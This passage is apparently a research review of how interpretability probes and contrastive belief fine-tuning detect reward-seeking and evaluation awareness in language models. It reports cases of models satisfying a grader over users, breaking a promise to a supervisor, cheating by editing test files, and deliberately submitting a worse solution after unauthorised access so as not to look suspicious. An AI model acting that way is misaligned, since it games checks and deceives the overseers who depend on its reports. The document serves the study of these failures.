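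A successful probe shows that a state carries information. To test whether the model uses that information, a researcher removes it, which is called ablation, and checks whether the model does worse. For example, a probe might give a word a 90% chance of being a noun and a 10% chance of being a verb, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A successful ablation would push both probabilities towards 50%, where there is 1 bit of uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how the model's later layers use a state, so Harding requires the ablation to have this effect on every good probe that could plausibly stand in for those layers.

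The ablation must also leave other information intact. In the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", a model should give "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it stops doing so after an ablation, that error alone doesn't show that the ablation removed the information that "man" is singular, because damage to the model's analysis of the sentence could also cause it.

Harding's test for misrepresentation checks whether correcting a model's hidden state also corrects its behavior. For example, a model might judge "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. A researcher changes the hidden state until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, the original state had misrepresented the word. If the hidden state had carried no information about nouns and verbs, there would have been no representation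 to correct.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third criterion. Harding argues that representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, but the paper argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success at a particular task. Papineau's vervet monkeys, which raise many false alarms, are a similar case. This is a fair objection to using misrepresentation to test whether a state represents anything. But error is still relevant to what a reward-tracking state is about, because a state aimed at the intended goal is mistaken in different situations from one aimed at a proxy.

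Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four standards for a state that represents whether sentences are true. It should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the facts, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across topics, and used by the model in producing its output. A state can meet each standard to a degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would be redundant to also require that the state be able to misrepresent, because any state that represents truth can assign a sentence the wrong truth value.

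Levinstein and Herrmann show that a probe's accuracy isn't enough to establish that it detects what a model believes. They tested a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained for this purpose. It was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its training sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probe had detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences. Many other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of test sentences, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

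An estimate of future reward should meet the same standards. It should predict success, stay similar when a problem is reworded, work for programming as well as mathematics, and affect what the model does. For the estimates to be coherent over time, each one should also equal the average of the estimates at the possible next steps.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, add that useful information may not be in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before it can act on the object's identity. A powerful probe can do that kind of processing itself, so it may find information that the model cannot use.

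### A small set of units that predicts success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for estimates of reward in language models that were solving problems, mostly in mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The value of a partly written answer was therefore the probability that the model would go on to reach the correct one.

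The probe was a small neural network that turned the hidden state at a chosen layer into a single number, the predicted reward. Training adjusted only the probe, not the language model, to minimize the sum of the probe's squared temporal difference errors, with almost no discounting.

Xu and colleagues then tested the probe after the model had read the question but before it began to answer. They measured how often the probe gave a higher prediction to a question the model would get right than to one it would get wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. On a different set of questions, the probe mostly scored above 0.8 when tested at the end of the completed answers.

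To find out how many positions in the hidden state the probe needed, Xu and colleagues ranked them by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe. They removed the lowest-ranked positions and tested the predictions again, continuing until only about 1% remained. The predictions hardly got worse. They call the remaining positions "value neurons", but don't claim that these correspond to biological neurons.

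Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict reward prediction errors from the model's average hidden state over a paragraph. To estimate these errors, they divided each answer into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from each break. They used the share of correct endings as an estimate of the value at that point. If 2 out of 10 endings are correct before a paragraph and 7 out of 10 after it, the value rises from 0.2 to 0.7, an error of about +0.5. They trained the probe only on paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction.

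Removing most of the inputs had little effect on this probe either. Xu and colleagues call the remaining units "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the cells that signal prediction errors in animals. The activation of one of them, unit 1517 in the fifth layer, peaked when the model found the key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail, and dipped when it made a mistake in one it had seemed likely to solve.

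These examples are clearer than the overall result. In a test on one model, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged 0.281 over all layers, where 1 would be a perfect match in order and 0 no relation. It was only 0.152 when smaller errors were included. Xu and colleagues also adjusted each unit's activity in the second probe's inputs by its average over the complete response, so a reading from an early paragraph depended partly on later activity.

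The predictions are still good enough to be useful. When three models wrote four candidates for each next paragraph, their average accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics problems was 72.3% if the second probe chose among the candidates and 66.1% if the choice was random. But because the probe made the choices, this result doesn't show that the models themselves use the information.

### What happened when the units were switched off

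To test whether the model's own performance depends on the value units, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. Their 7-billion-parameter model had been trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and normally solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems. For comparison, they set to zero the same number of units chosen at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token, or by Wanda, a method for finding the parts of a network that matter most to its output.

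| Layer | Value units off | Random units off | Next-token units off | Wanda's units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Switching off the value units in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on two other sets of reasoning problems, from 93.0% to 52.8% on one and from 82.2% to 66.2% on the other. Factual recall barely changed, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. Xu and colleagues made this comparison only in layer 2, where the effect on mathematics was the smallest of the four layers.

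The model clearly depends on these units, but perhaps not for estimating reward. A person who lost track of how well an exam was going could still do much of the arithmetic, so an accuracy of 1.2% suggests wider damage than the loss of a reward estimate. The results on factual questions don't rule this out, because those questions presumably need only short answers, which could survive a fault that disrupts long chains of reasoning. Harding's requirement that an ablation preserve other information is meant for this situation, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether theirs met it.

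The researchers describe the ablations as preliminary evidence and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different units. The selected units might also overlap with units that have unusually large activations, and zeroing a large activation changes the input to later layers more than zeroing a small one. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

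Some of their comparisons test whether the size of the units explains the result. In layer 2, they tried four other ways of selecting unusually large or influential parts of the network. The most damaging of these lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8%, far above the 37.0% for value units, so size alone probably doesn't explain the result in that layer. They did not repeat this comparison in layers 3 to 5. In layer 3, selecting units with Wanda, which considers the size of their activity but not reward, lowered accuracy by 27 points.

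Another ablation tested whether the two kinds of unit are connected. In a larger model, Xu and colleagues switched off the top 20% of value units in earlier layers, and the peaks and dips of unit 1517 moved to different places. Switching off a random 20% had little effect on its pattern. One would expect these results if later units compute errors from earlier estimates, but also if the ablation had disrupted the model's reasoning.

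By Harding's criteria, the value units carry information about success, and there is suggestive evidence that the model uses it. Nobody has yet tried to correct these units when they are wrong. A researcher could find solutions in which the model has made a mistake but the predicted reward stays high, lower the units' activity to the level typical of a failing solution, and see whether the model goes back and finds the mistake. An improvement would be better evidence than a collapse in performance, since general damage rarely makes a model better at mathematics.

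### What the value units might be about

Even if the value units carry an estimate that the model uses, that estimate may be about whether the answer is correct, whether it passes the check, or how confident the model is. Correct answers and passed checks occurred together because the reward was a check of the final answer. Confidence went with both because models tend to be more confident about questions they get right. Similarly, the CoinRun critic's estimate could be about the coin, the wall or the reward.

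Some of the prediction may come from simpler features of the question, such as its length. Across the same four models and two sets of questions, question length alone scored 0.62, close to the value units' 0.67. For the smallest model, question length was the better predictor on both sets. A unit that responds to long or complicated questions would therefore look like an estimate of reward before the answer begins. Sensitivity to these features would not explain as well why the predictions become more accurate by the end of the answer.

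The units' history doesn't settle the question either. Xu and colleagues also trained probes on the 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning and compared its top 1% of value units with those of the trained version. Of the units in either set, 28.3% were in both, compared with 0.5% expected by chance, which means each set shared about 44% of its units with the other. Many of the units therefore predicted success before the model had received any reward from an answer check. Reinforcement learning may have kept or repurposed these units, but it did not create them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had already reported signs of this kind of learning inside Llama 3 70B as it learned tasks from examples in its prompt.

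*How's it going?*, a New York University study by a team including philosopher David Chalmers and researcher Pavel Izmailov, offers a clue about what such states track. The researchers trained language models in mazes made of emoji, chosen because they had no obvious good or bad associations. Moving to a ruler earned a reward, and moving to a card index brought a penalty. Comparing the models' internal activity before the two kinds of move gave the researchers a direction in hidden-state space that pointed towards reward and away from punishment.

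This direction also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions, which had nothing to do with rulers, even among answers given with similar confidence. Adding the direction to the activity of a model that had never seen the maze changed how positive its answers sounded, how confident it was, and how often it backtracked or refused requests. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji gave the same effects, so they did not depend on rulers in particular.

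The researchers suggest that the direction tracks how well things are going for the model's goals, and that training by reward uses a state the model already had. If so, the state would resemble a general sense of progress rather than something specific to rulers or mathematics, and its value would depend on what the model was trying to do at the time. The results make it less likely that confidence is the whole explanation, at least for this direction. They don't show whether the direction tracks correct answers or answers that a grader would accept, because the researchers scored the questions by the correct answers.

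### An experiment that would separate the candidates

The test requires questions for which the model represents which answer is correct, which answer will pass, and that the two differ. Questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly are not enough. If the value units gave a high reading on such a question, they might be tracking confidence, but they might equally be tracking correctness and reading high because the model represents its wrong answer as correct.

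A researcher could start with easy arithmetic problems that the model nearly always solves. In half of the prompts, the researcher would tell the model that the automatic checker is working normally. In the other half, the researcher would tell it that the checker's answer key has an error that makes it accept one particular wrong answer and reject the right one. The checker would actually have this error. Within each half, some prompts would ask for the true answer and others for the wrong one. The researcher would identify the value units using ordinary problems and would not retrain the probe, because a retrained probe would learn whichever label it was given.

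| Requested answer | Checker | Reading if the units follow correctness | Reading if they follow the check | Reading if they follow confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Normal | High | High | High |
| True | Faulty | High | Low | High |
| False | Normal | Low | Low | High |
| False | Faulty | Low | High | High |

Ordinary problems correspond only to the first row, where all the candidates agree. High readings in all four rows could reflect either confidence or a general sense of progress, since the model does what the prompt asks every time. The researcher could tell these apart by adding harder problems and prompts that the model fails to follow.

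The readings would show only what the units respond to. To test whether the units influence the model's aim, the researcher could describe the faulty checker without asking for either answer, let the model begin a solution, and then copy in the units' activity from another solution. Activity from a solution that was going well might make the model settle on its current answer, and activity from a failing one might make it look for another. If the units direct the model towards passing the check, the activity from a failing solution should push it from the true answer to the one the checker accepts. If they direct it towards correctness, the same activity should make it recheck its arithmetic and return to the true answer.

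A model that reads about a faulty checker may respond differently from one that has learned about the fault through reward, so a second version of this experiment could train copies of the model with the faulty checker. Even then, the experiment would show only what the units respond to now. On a historical theory such as Shea's, what they represent depends on which of the candidates explained the model's success in its original training, when the candidates always coincided.

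### A navigating model's map and plans

Estimates of success don't reveal what a model is trying to succeed at. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B with a goal stated in its prompt. The model received a text drawing of a grid with walls and had to move to a goal square, one step at a time. The whole grid was always visible, so a program could calculate the best moves.

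Arghal and colleagues first looked at the model's behaviour and found that it chose the best move less often as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore seemed to respond to the task rather than to accidental features of the layout.

The model was less consistent when the grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

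Arghal and colleagues suggest that the language model had learned from text that keys usually bring progress in games. The keys-and-chests agent also collected useless keys, but it had been rewarded in training for using keys to open chests. Nobody had trained the language model on these grids, and its prompt included the goal. A model can apparently learn a proxy from associations in text as well as from reward.

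In the second part of the study, Arghal and colleagues looked for a map inside the model. They trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state and a square's coordinates, whether the square was a wall, the goal, the model's position or empty. It was right about 70% of the time. The map was blurred, with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal, but even on the largest grids the probe's best guesses for the goal and the model's position were on average less than two steps off. On eleven-by-eleven grids, the probe's accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler, linear probe. The hidden state therefore contains the information, but it may not be in a format that the model can easily use.

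Arghal and colleagues then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were among the best on that map. Among the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right if the map had been accurate. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Similarly, a cleaning robot whose goal is to remove dust can still miss some because it has the wrong location for it.

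The figures support this conclusion only in part. The model has only four possible moves, and two are often equally good, so a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (about 87% versus 82.5%). If the decoded map exactly matched the model's internal representation of the grid, we would expect the decoded map to predict the moves better. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing a single square for the goal and another for the model's position when the decoded map was blurred, and the fit did improve when they allowed several candidates for each.

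Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once from its hidden state. It predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model began its written reasoning and 66.5% of the time just before the model wrote that move, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer sequences were easier to predict from the earlier hidden state, which gave the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Accuracy in reading the map also fell from 75% to 60% after the reasoning. Reasoning seems to replace a rough representation of the grid and the route with a clearer representation of the next move.

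It is less certain that the model uses the states that the probes read. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. The model's choice of move changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Replacing activity in a single layer had no effect at the tokens where the probes had found the map. In Harding's terms, the map carries information, but the experiments have not shown that the model uses the copy the probes found.

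### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Arghal and colleagues looked inside the model partly because behaviour is limited evidence of a model's goals. A model may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. It may also do what its designers want for a different reason, such as that behaving well during testing helps it achieve something else later. More observations of the same kind would not reveal either explanation.

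Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh, who showed that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from experiments on its behaviour, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must see its whole environment, always choose the best action for its goal, and carry that goal perfectly into new environments. The observer must also be free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions, and GPT-OSS-20B did not meet them even on small grids.

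Bellot, Richens and Everitt proved in 2025 that differences between an agent's internal picture of the world and the real environment strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals. A model that heads for the wrong square may have that square as its goal, or it may misrepresent where its goal is. Rajcic and Søgaard add that behavioural methods work poorly when goals are vague or incompletely specified, and when several agents interact.

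An accurate map would help with the problem that Bellot and colleagues describe, because an observer could judge each move by how the model represented the grid. But the map is descriptive. It marks a square as the goal because the prompt labels it that way, and a model told to avoid that square would presumably mark it too. The decoded plans come closer to directive content because they concern what the model is about to do, but an observer can't tell from a plan to go to a square whether the model is going for the goal or for the key beside it.

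### Internal signs of a grader

A model under test can also carry information about the test. Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major Claude release, and its recent cards discuss evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on one of these reports, notes that Claude Opus 4.8 stated this awareness more often than Opus 4.7 or Claude Mythos did. Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite, but Anthropic seems confident that they were wrong.

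*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down, and that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. According to *New Claude Opus 4.8*, a study guide to a video about the model, Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it sometimes recognized it was being graded without mentioning it. The guide reports awareness that nothing in the prompt had invited in about 5% of sampled episodes, though this figure is second-hand and best treated as approximate.

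Anthropic has looked for similar signs during training. *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from post-training. The system used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activity into many separate features, with only a few active at a time. The features it monitored included some for evaluation awareness and some for reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring.

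Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, which establishes only a correlation. A feature labelled "reward hacking" would be the most direct sign that a model had noticed an environment it could exploit, but the same label could fit a feature that responds when the model finds a flaw in the scoring, when it plans to exploit the flaw, or when it reads about somebody else doing so. Only a feature that responds to the model's own plan would show that the model was aiming at the score.

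To find out whether such states affect behaviour, researchers have to change them. An early-2026 system card from Anthropic describes experiments that inhibited a model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and then repeated behavioural audits, including tests for deception and flattery. This is a version of Harding's test for use. If the model deceives more when the representation is inhibited, some of its earlier honesty probably depended on recognizing the test. Researchers would also need to inhibit unrelated states to the same extent, because any disturbance of that size might make the model less honest. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, either the recognition had no influence or the model also encoded it somewhere the intervention didn't reach.

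Even a strong effect would not show that the model was aimed at pleasing its grader. A pupil who knows that work will be marked may simply take more care to get it right. Evidence of that aim would require a state that tracks what the grader will accept when this differs from what is correct, and that changes the model's answer. Contrastive belief tests look for the same difference in behaviour by teaching a model that its grader and its users want different things. Xu and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a model's internal estimate of reward and its visible behaviour might help identify models that adapt to being evaluated, but they present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

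## Whether language models follow the grader or the people they serve

Suppose a company trains a language model to write computer programs, and the grader runs a set of tests on each program. One model might aim to write programs that work, and another to write programs that pass the tests. If only working programs pass, both models do best by writing the same program, so they earn the same reward and training favours neither. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something other than what the people using the program want.

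In CoinRun, the experimenters could separate the goal from its proxy by moving the coin. This separation is harder to make with a grader, because a model responds to what it believes the grader will reward, and it may have formed that belief long before the test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, therefore changed those beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

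### Reward-seeking as sensitivity to a belief

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and makes its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. "Grader" here means whatever scores the model in training, evaluates it in a test or monitors it in use. A model can earn a lot of reward without being reward-seeking in this sense, as the CoinRun agent did in its original levels, where it didn't represent any grader. A model that worked out what the grader rewards but didn't let this affect its behaviour wouldn't count as reward-seeking either.

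Under this causal definition, a model seeks reward to the extent that it would behave differently if it believed the grader rewarded something else. That extent can vary by type of task. A model may try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but think about graders when it gets a coding task that resembles its training.

Some models write out their reasoning about graders. In an example from a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some of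 those actions must therefore have come without written reasoning about the grader, so reading a model's reasoning will miss some cases.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference, which looked like loyalty to them, but its stated reason was that graders would reward this choice.

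### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model further on invented documents written as though some claim were true. They used about 4,600 documents for each claim, including news articles, academic papers and company style guides. The documents described what the grader or somebody else preferred but never showed an AI acting on that preference, because the model might then have simply imitated the behaviour.

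Most of the claims concerned harmless points of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a loop that adds one item at a time or with a one-line formula called a list comprehension, and neither is the correct choice. The other choices were between single and double quotation marks, and between code that handles errors gracefully and code that stops at the first error.

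Suppose researchers teach a model only that the grader rewards comprehensions, and it starts writing more of them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may be serving users, having inferred that they like comprehensions too because the grader presumably rewards what users like. Højmark and colleagues call this inference belief transfer, and it confounded their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European Union law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Models trained to please different authorities changed their style by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the test couldn't identify which authority each model was trying to please.

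The solution was to teach two opposing preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions while users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the grader gap is the difference between them:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops − rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions

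If the first copy writes comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the grader gap is 30 percentage points. A model that wrote comprehensions 90% of the time regardless of anyone's preferences would have a gap of zero. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap.

Percentages can hide an effect when the habit is strong, because a rate of 95% can rise by at most 5 points. Højmark and colleagues therefore mostly report the gap in log-odds, where the odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 93.1% both multiply the odds by 1.5, so they count as equal.

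A simplified calculation makes clear what the gap measures. Let h be the model's habitual log-odds of writing comprehensions, g the pull of the grader's preference and u the pull of the users'. The first copy's log-odds are h + g − u, and the second copy's are h − g + u. Subtracting gives

gap = 2 × (g − u)

The gap between the two copies doesn't reflect the habit or anything else that affected both equally, such as a general reminder that comprehensions exist. It compares the grader's influence on the model with the users' influence, so a large gap may mean that the grader has a strong influence or that the users have very little.

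The researchers also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, which represented the developer, and between the grader and an invented EU regulation, which they expected to matter least. A model might follow the grader over users because it wanted to obey its developer and thought the grader expressed the developer's policy. The comparison with the leadership helps exclude this innocent explanation, because the model could hardly think so after learning that the developer's leaders wanted the opposite.

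### Checkpoints from o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints of o3, versions saved at different stages of training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant to increase the model's abilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies, enough to cover every pair of authorities and every point of style in both directions. They then measured the copies' programming style on 14 sets of coding tasks.

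On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but it was smaller on two other sets of tasks, where the evidence was mixed.

The flat gaps between the other authorities are weaker evidence than they may seem. If recall of the documents simply improved at later checkpoints, every authority's influence would grow in proportion. Large gaps would widen and gaps near zero would stay almost unchanged, which is roughly the observed pattern. Højmark and colleagues separately examined both this explanation and the possibility that longer reasoning at later checkpoints created more chances for recall, and concluded that neither adequately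 explained the change. The grader's lead could also have grown because users, leadership and EU law all lost influence equally, but it grew over an invented regulation too, which presumably had little influence to lose.

A preference about quotation marks is of no importance to anyone, and a model that ignores what the leadership thinks of them has done little wrong. The next experiment was about honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, called Broken Promises Coding, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't complete its task without that tool. The figures are the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

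| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the leadership demanded honesty made almost no difference. Its broken promises nearly disappeared, however, when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks, so documents to that effect added nothing new.

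The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often than usual in both conditions. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, regardless of who wanted it. This may also have lowered the late checkpoint's rates, but it can't explain the difference between those rates, because both sets of documents discussed honesty.

In one run, which the researchers selected as an example, the late checkpoint noted in its reasoning that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then considered whether its task might be a test of that rule, treating even the leadership's wishes as a clue to how it might be graded. It concluded that the grader was probably running unit tests, which an honest admission of failure would not pass, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway.

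The documents had described situations much like this test, so the researchers ran another test, Log Falsification, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

Schoen, who co-wrote the paper, describes a simpler environment in which prompts contain both a direct instruction and a hint about what earns reward. The model leaned more towards the hint as reinforcement learning for capabilities continued. The result agrees with the fine-tuning results and doesn't depend on implanted beliefs, but it shares the weakness of all tests that state the reward in the prompt.

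The evidence of an increase comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have influenced the model as intended. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could have either cause. The Olmo result does at least count against assuming that any reinforcement learning will make a model follow its grader.

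### Models with a known target

Højmark and colleagues tried their test on models whose target they already knew, because a test that always pointed to the grader would be useless. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

To make each version, the researchers put the original model in an office-like setting where documents expressed conflicting preferences, and instructed it to act for one authority. They kept the runs in which it did so and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own goal rather than an instruction. They then trained the model on the rewritten runs.

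On short Python problems, the test identified the right authority every time. The version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training it to please users had the weakest effect of the three kinds of training. That training still moved the model towards users compared with the original.

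That defence is plausible, but it supports the size of a change in the gap better than the sign of any single gap. The documents about one authority might also be more believable than those about another, even though the researchers tried to match them. This would shift the gap in the same direction at every checkpoint without making it grow over training. So there is better evidence that o3 came to follow the grader more than that it cared more about the grader than about users at any one stage.

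Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that they hadn't trained. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to produce models that cheat on coding tasks by editing the files that contain the tests. One began as gpt-oss-120b and the other as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figures are for comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the grader's three opponents:

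| Model | Grader gap before training to cheat | Grader gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed its training more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5 did, which fits the difference between them. The documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning to cheat in one way had apparently made the models more responsive to graders' preferences, even on something as unrelated as how to build a list.

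These models check the method less conclusively than the three with a planted target, because nobody knew beforehand whether they were reward-seekers. A model can learn to cheat through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering what a grader rewards. If the gap had stayed the same, such a habit could have explained the result without casting doubt on the test. Still, the increases are what one would expect if the test works and training that rewards cheating teaches a model to attend to its grader.

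### What the gap leaves open

The method relies on the distinction between descriptive and directive states. The documents change the model's belief about what the grader rewards, which is a descriptive state. From how the model then behaves, the researchers infer what it is trying to bring about, which is a directive state.

But two models can respond to the same belief for different reasons. One may value the grader's approval for itself. The other may have a further aim and seek approval because a low score would lead its developers to modify it. Højmark and colleagues call these terminal and instrumental reward-seeking, and say their definition doesn't distinguish between the two. Both models do what they believe the grader rewards, as long as it is present and its scores have consequences.

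To distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification, a researcher could add documents describing a kind of task that graders still score but whose scores the developers never use for training or any other decision. The first model would still seek high scores on those tasks, but the second would have no reason to, so its grader gap on them should shrink.

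The gap also doesn't show which internal state is responsible. Fine-tuning makes small changes throughout a network, and the researchers observe only the programs the models write. But the two copies had nearly the same training except for who prefers what, so a researcher could transfer activity from one to the other, layer by layer, while both worked on the same problem, and look for the place where the transfer changed the programming style. That would probably locate the belief about the grader, but not whatever makes the model act on the belief, because both copies share it. To find this, the researcher would have to compare models with small and large gaps, such as the early and late checkpoints.

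Activation evidence from Anthropic partly addresses this, since suppressing a representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. On a historical theory, neither kind of evidence settles what such a representation is about, because approval and good work mostly occurred together in training.

The models tested also differ somewhat from the models of interest. The researchers draw conclusions about a checkpoint from copies trained on about 20 million tokens of fictional documents, and they did not check broadly whether this training changed the copies in other ways. Most of the tasks were short. In more complicated ones, the copies sometimes failed to use what they had learned from the documents, even if they could recall it when asked. A more capable model might also recognize the belief as implanted.

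### Several targets behind one grader

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* divides "following the grader" into several aims. A fitness-seeker is an AI that aims at something closely tied to its own selection, either by training that strengthens its behaviour or by developers who choose it for use. The ordinary reward-seeker, which wants a high total reward in the current episode (one complete run at a task), is one type of fitness-seeker.

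Another kind of fitness-seeker seeks the return on its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. This return determines how strongly reinforcement learning strengthens the action. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 5 now or a reward of 6 in twenty steps, and the discount is 0.95 per step. An agent that wants the highest total for the episode will wait for the 6. An agent that wants the highest return on its current action will take the 5, because the later reward is worth only 6 × 0.95²⁰, or about 2.2, when discounted. Other fitness-seekers might want developers to deploy them, whatever reward they earn.

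The contrastive test would treat most of these alike. If a model believes the grader rewards comprehensions, writing them raises both its total reward and the return on its action. An AI that wanted to be deployed is harder to classify. It might side with OpenAI's leadership against the grader, because the leadership decides which models the company releases. It would then have a negative grader gap, like a model that serves its developer, even though it would be serving itself.

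The proposed test, in which nobody uses the scores, would also give an ambiguous result. A model that feared modification would stop pursuing high scores, but so would one that wanted training to strengthen its actions, since unused scores don't strengthen anything. Only a model that cared about the score itself would continue.

The differences can matter in practice. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, but deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It gave up some of its score to avoid suspicion, so its target in that episode was closer to an overseer's approval than to the score a program computed.

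Models may not always have a single grader in mind. Schoen thinks they do in many environments, since they reason about a literal grader and search for its files, but that they also seem to reason more generally about kinds of task and who would be likely to grade them. The grader in the documents is an automatic program that OpenAI uses to score code, so it is uncertain how well it matches the one a model has learned to think about. A poor match would tend to make the gap too small.

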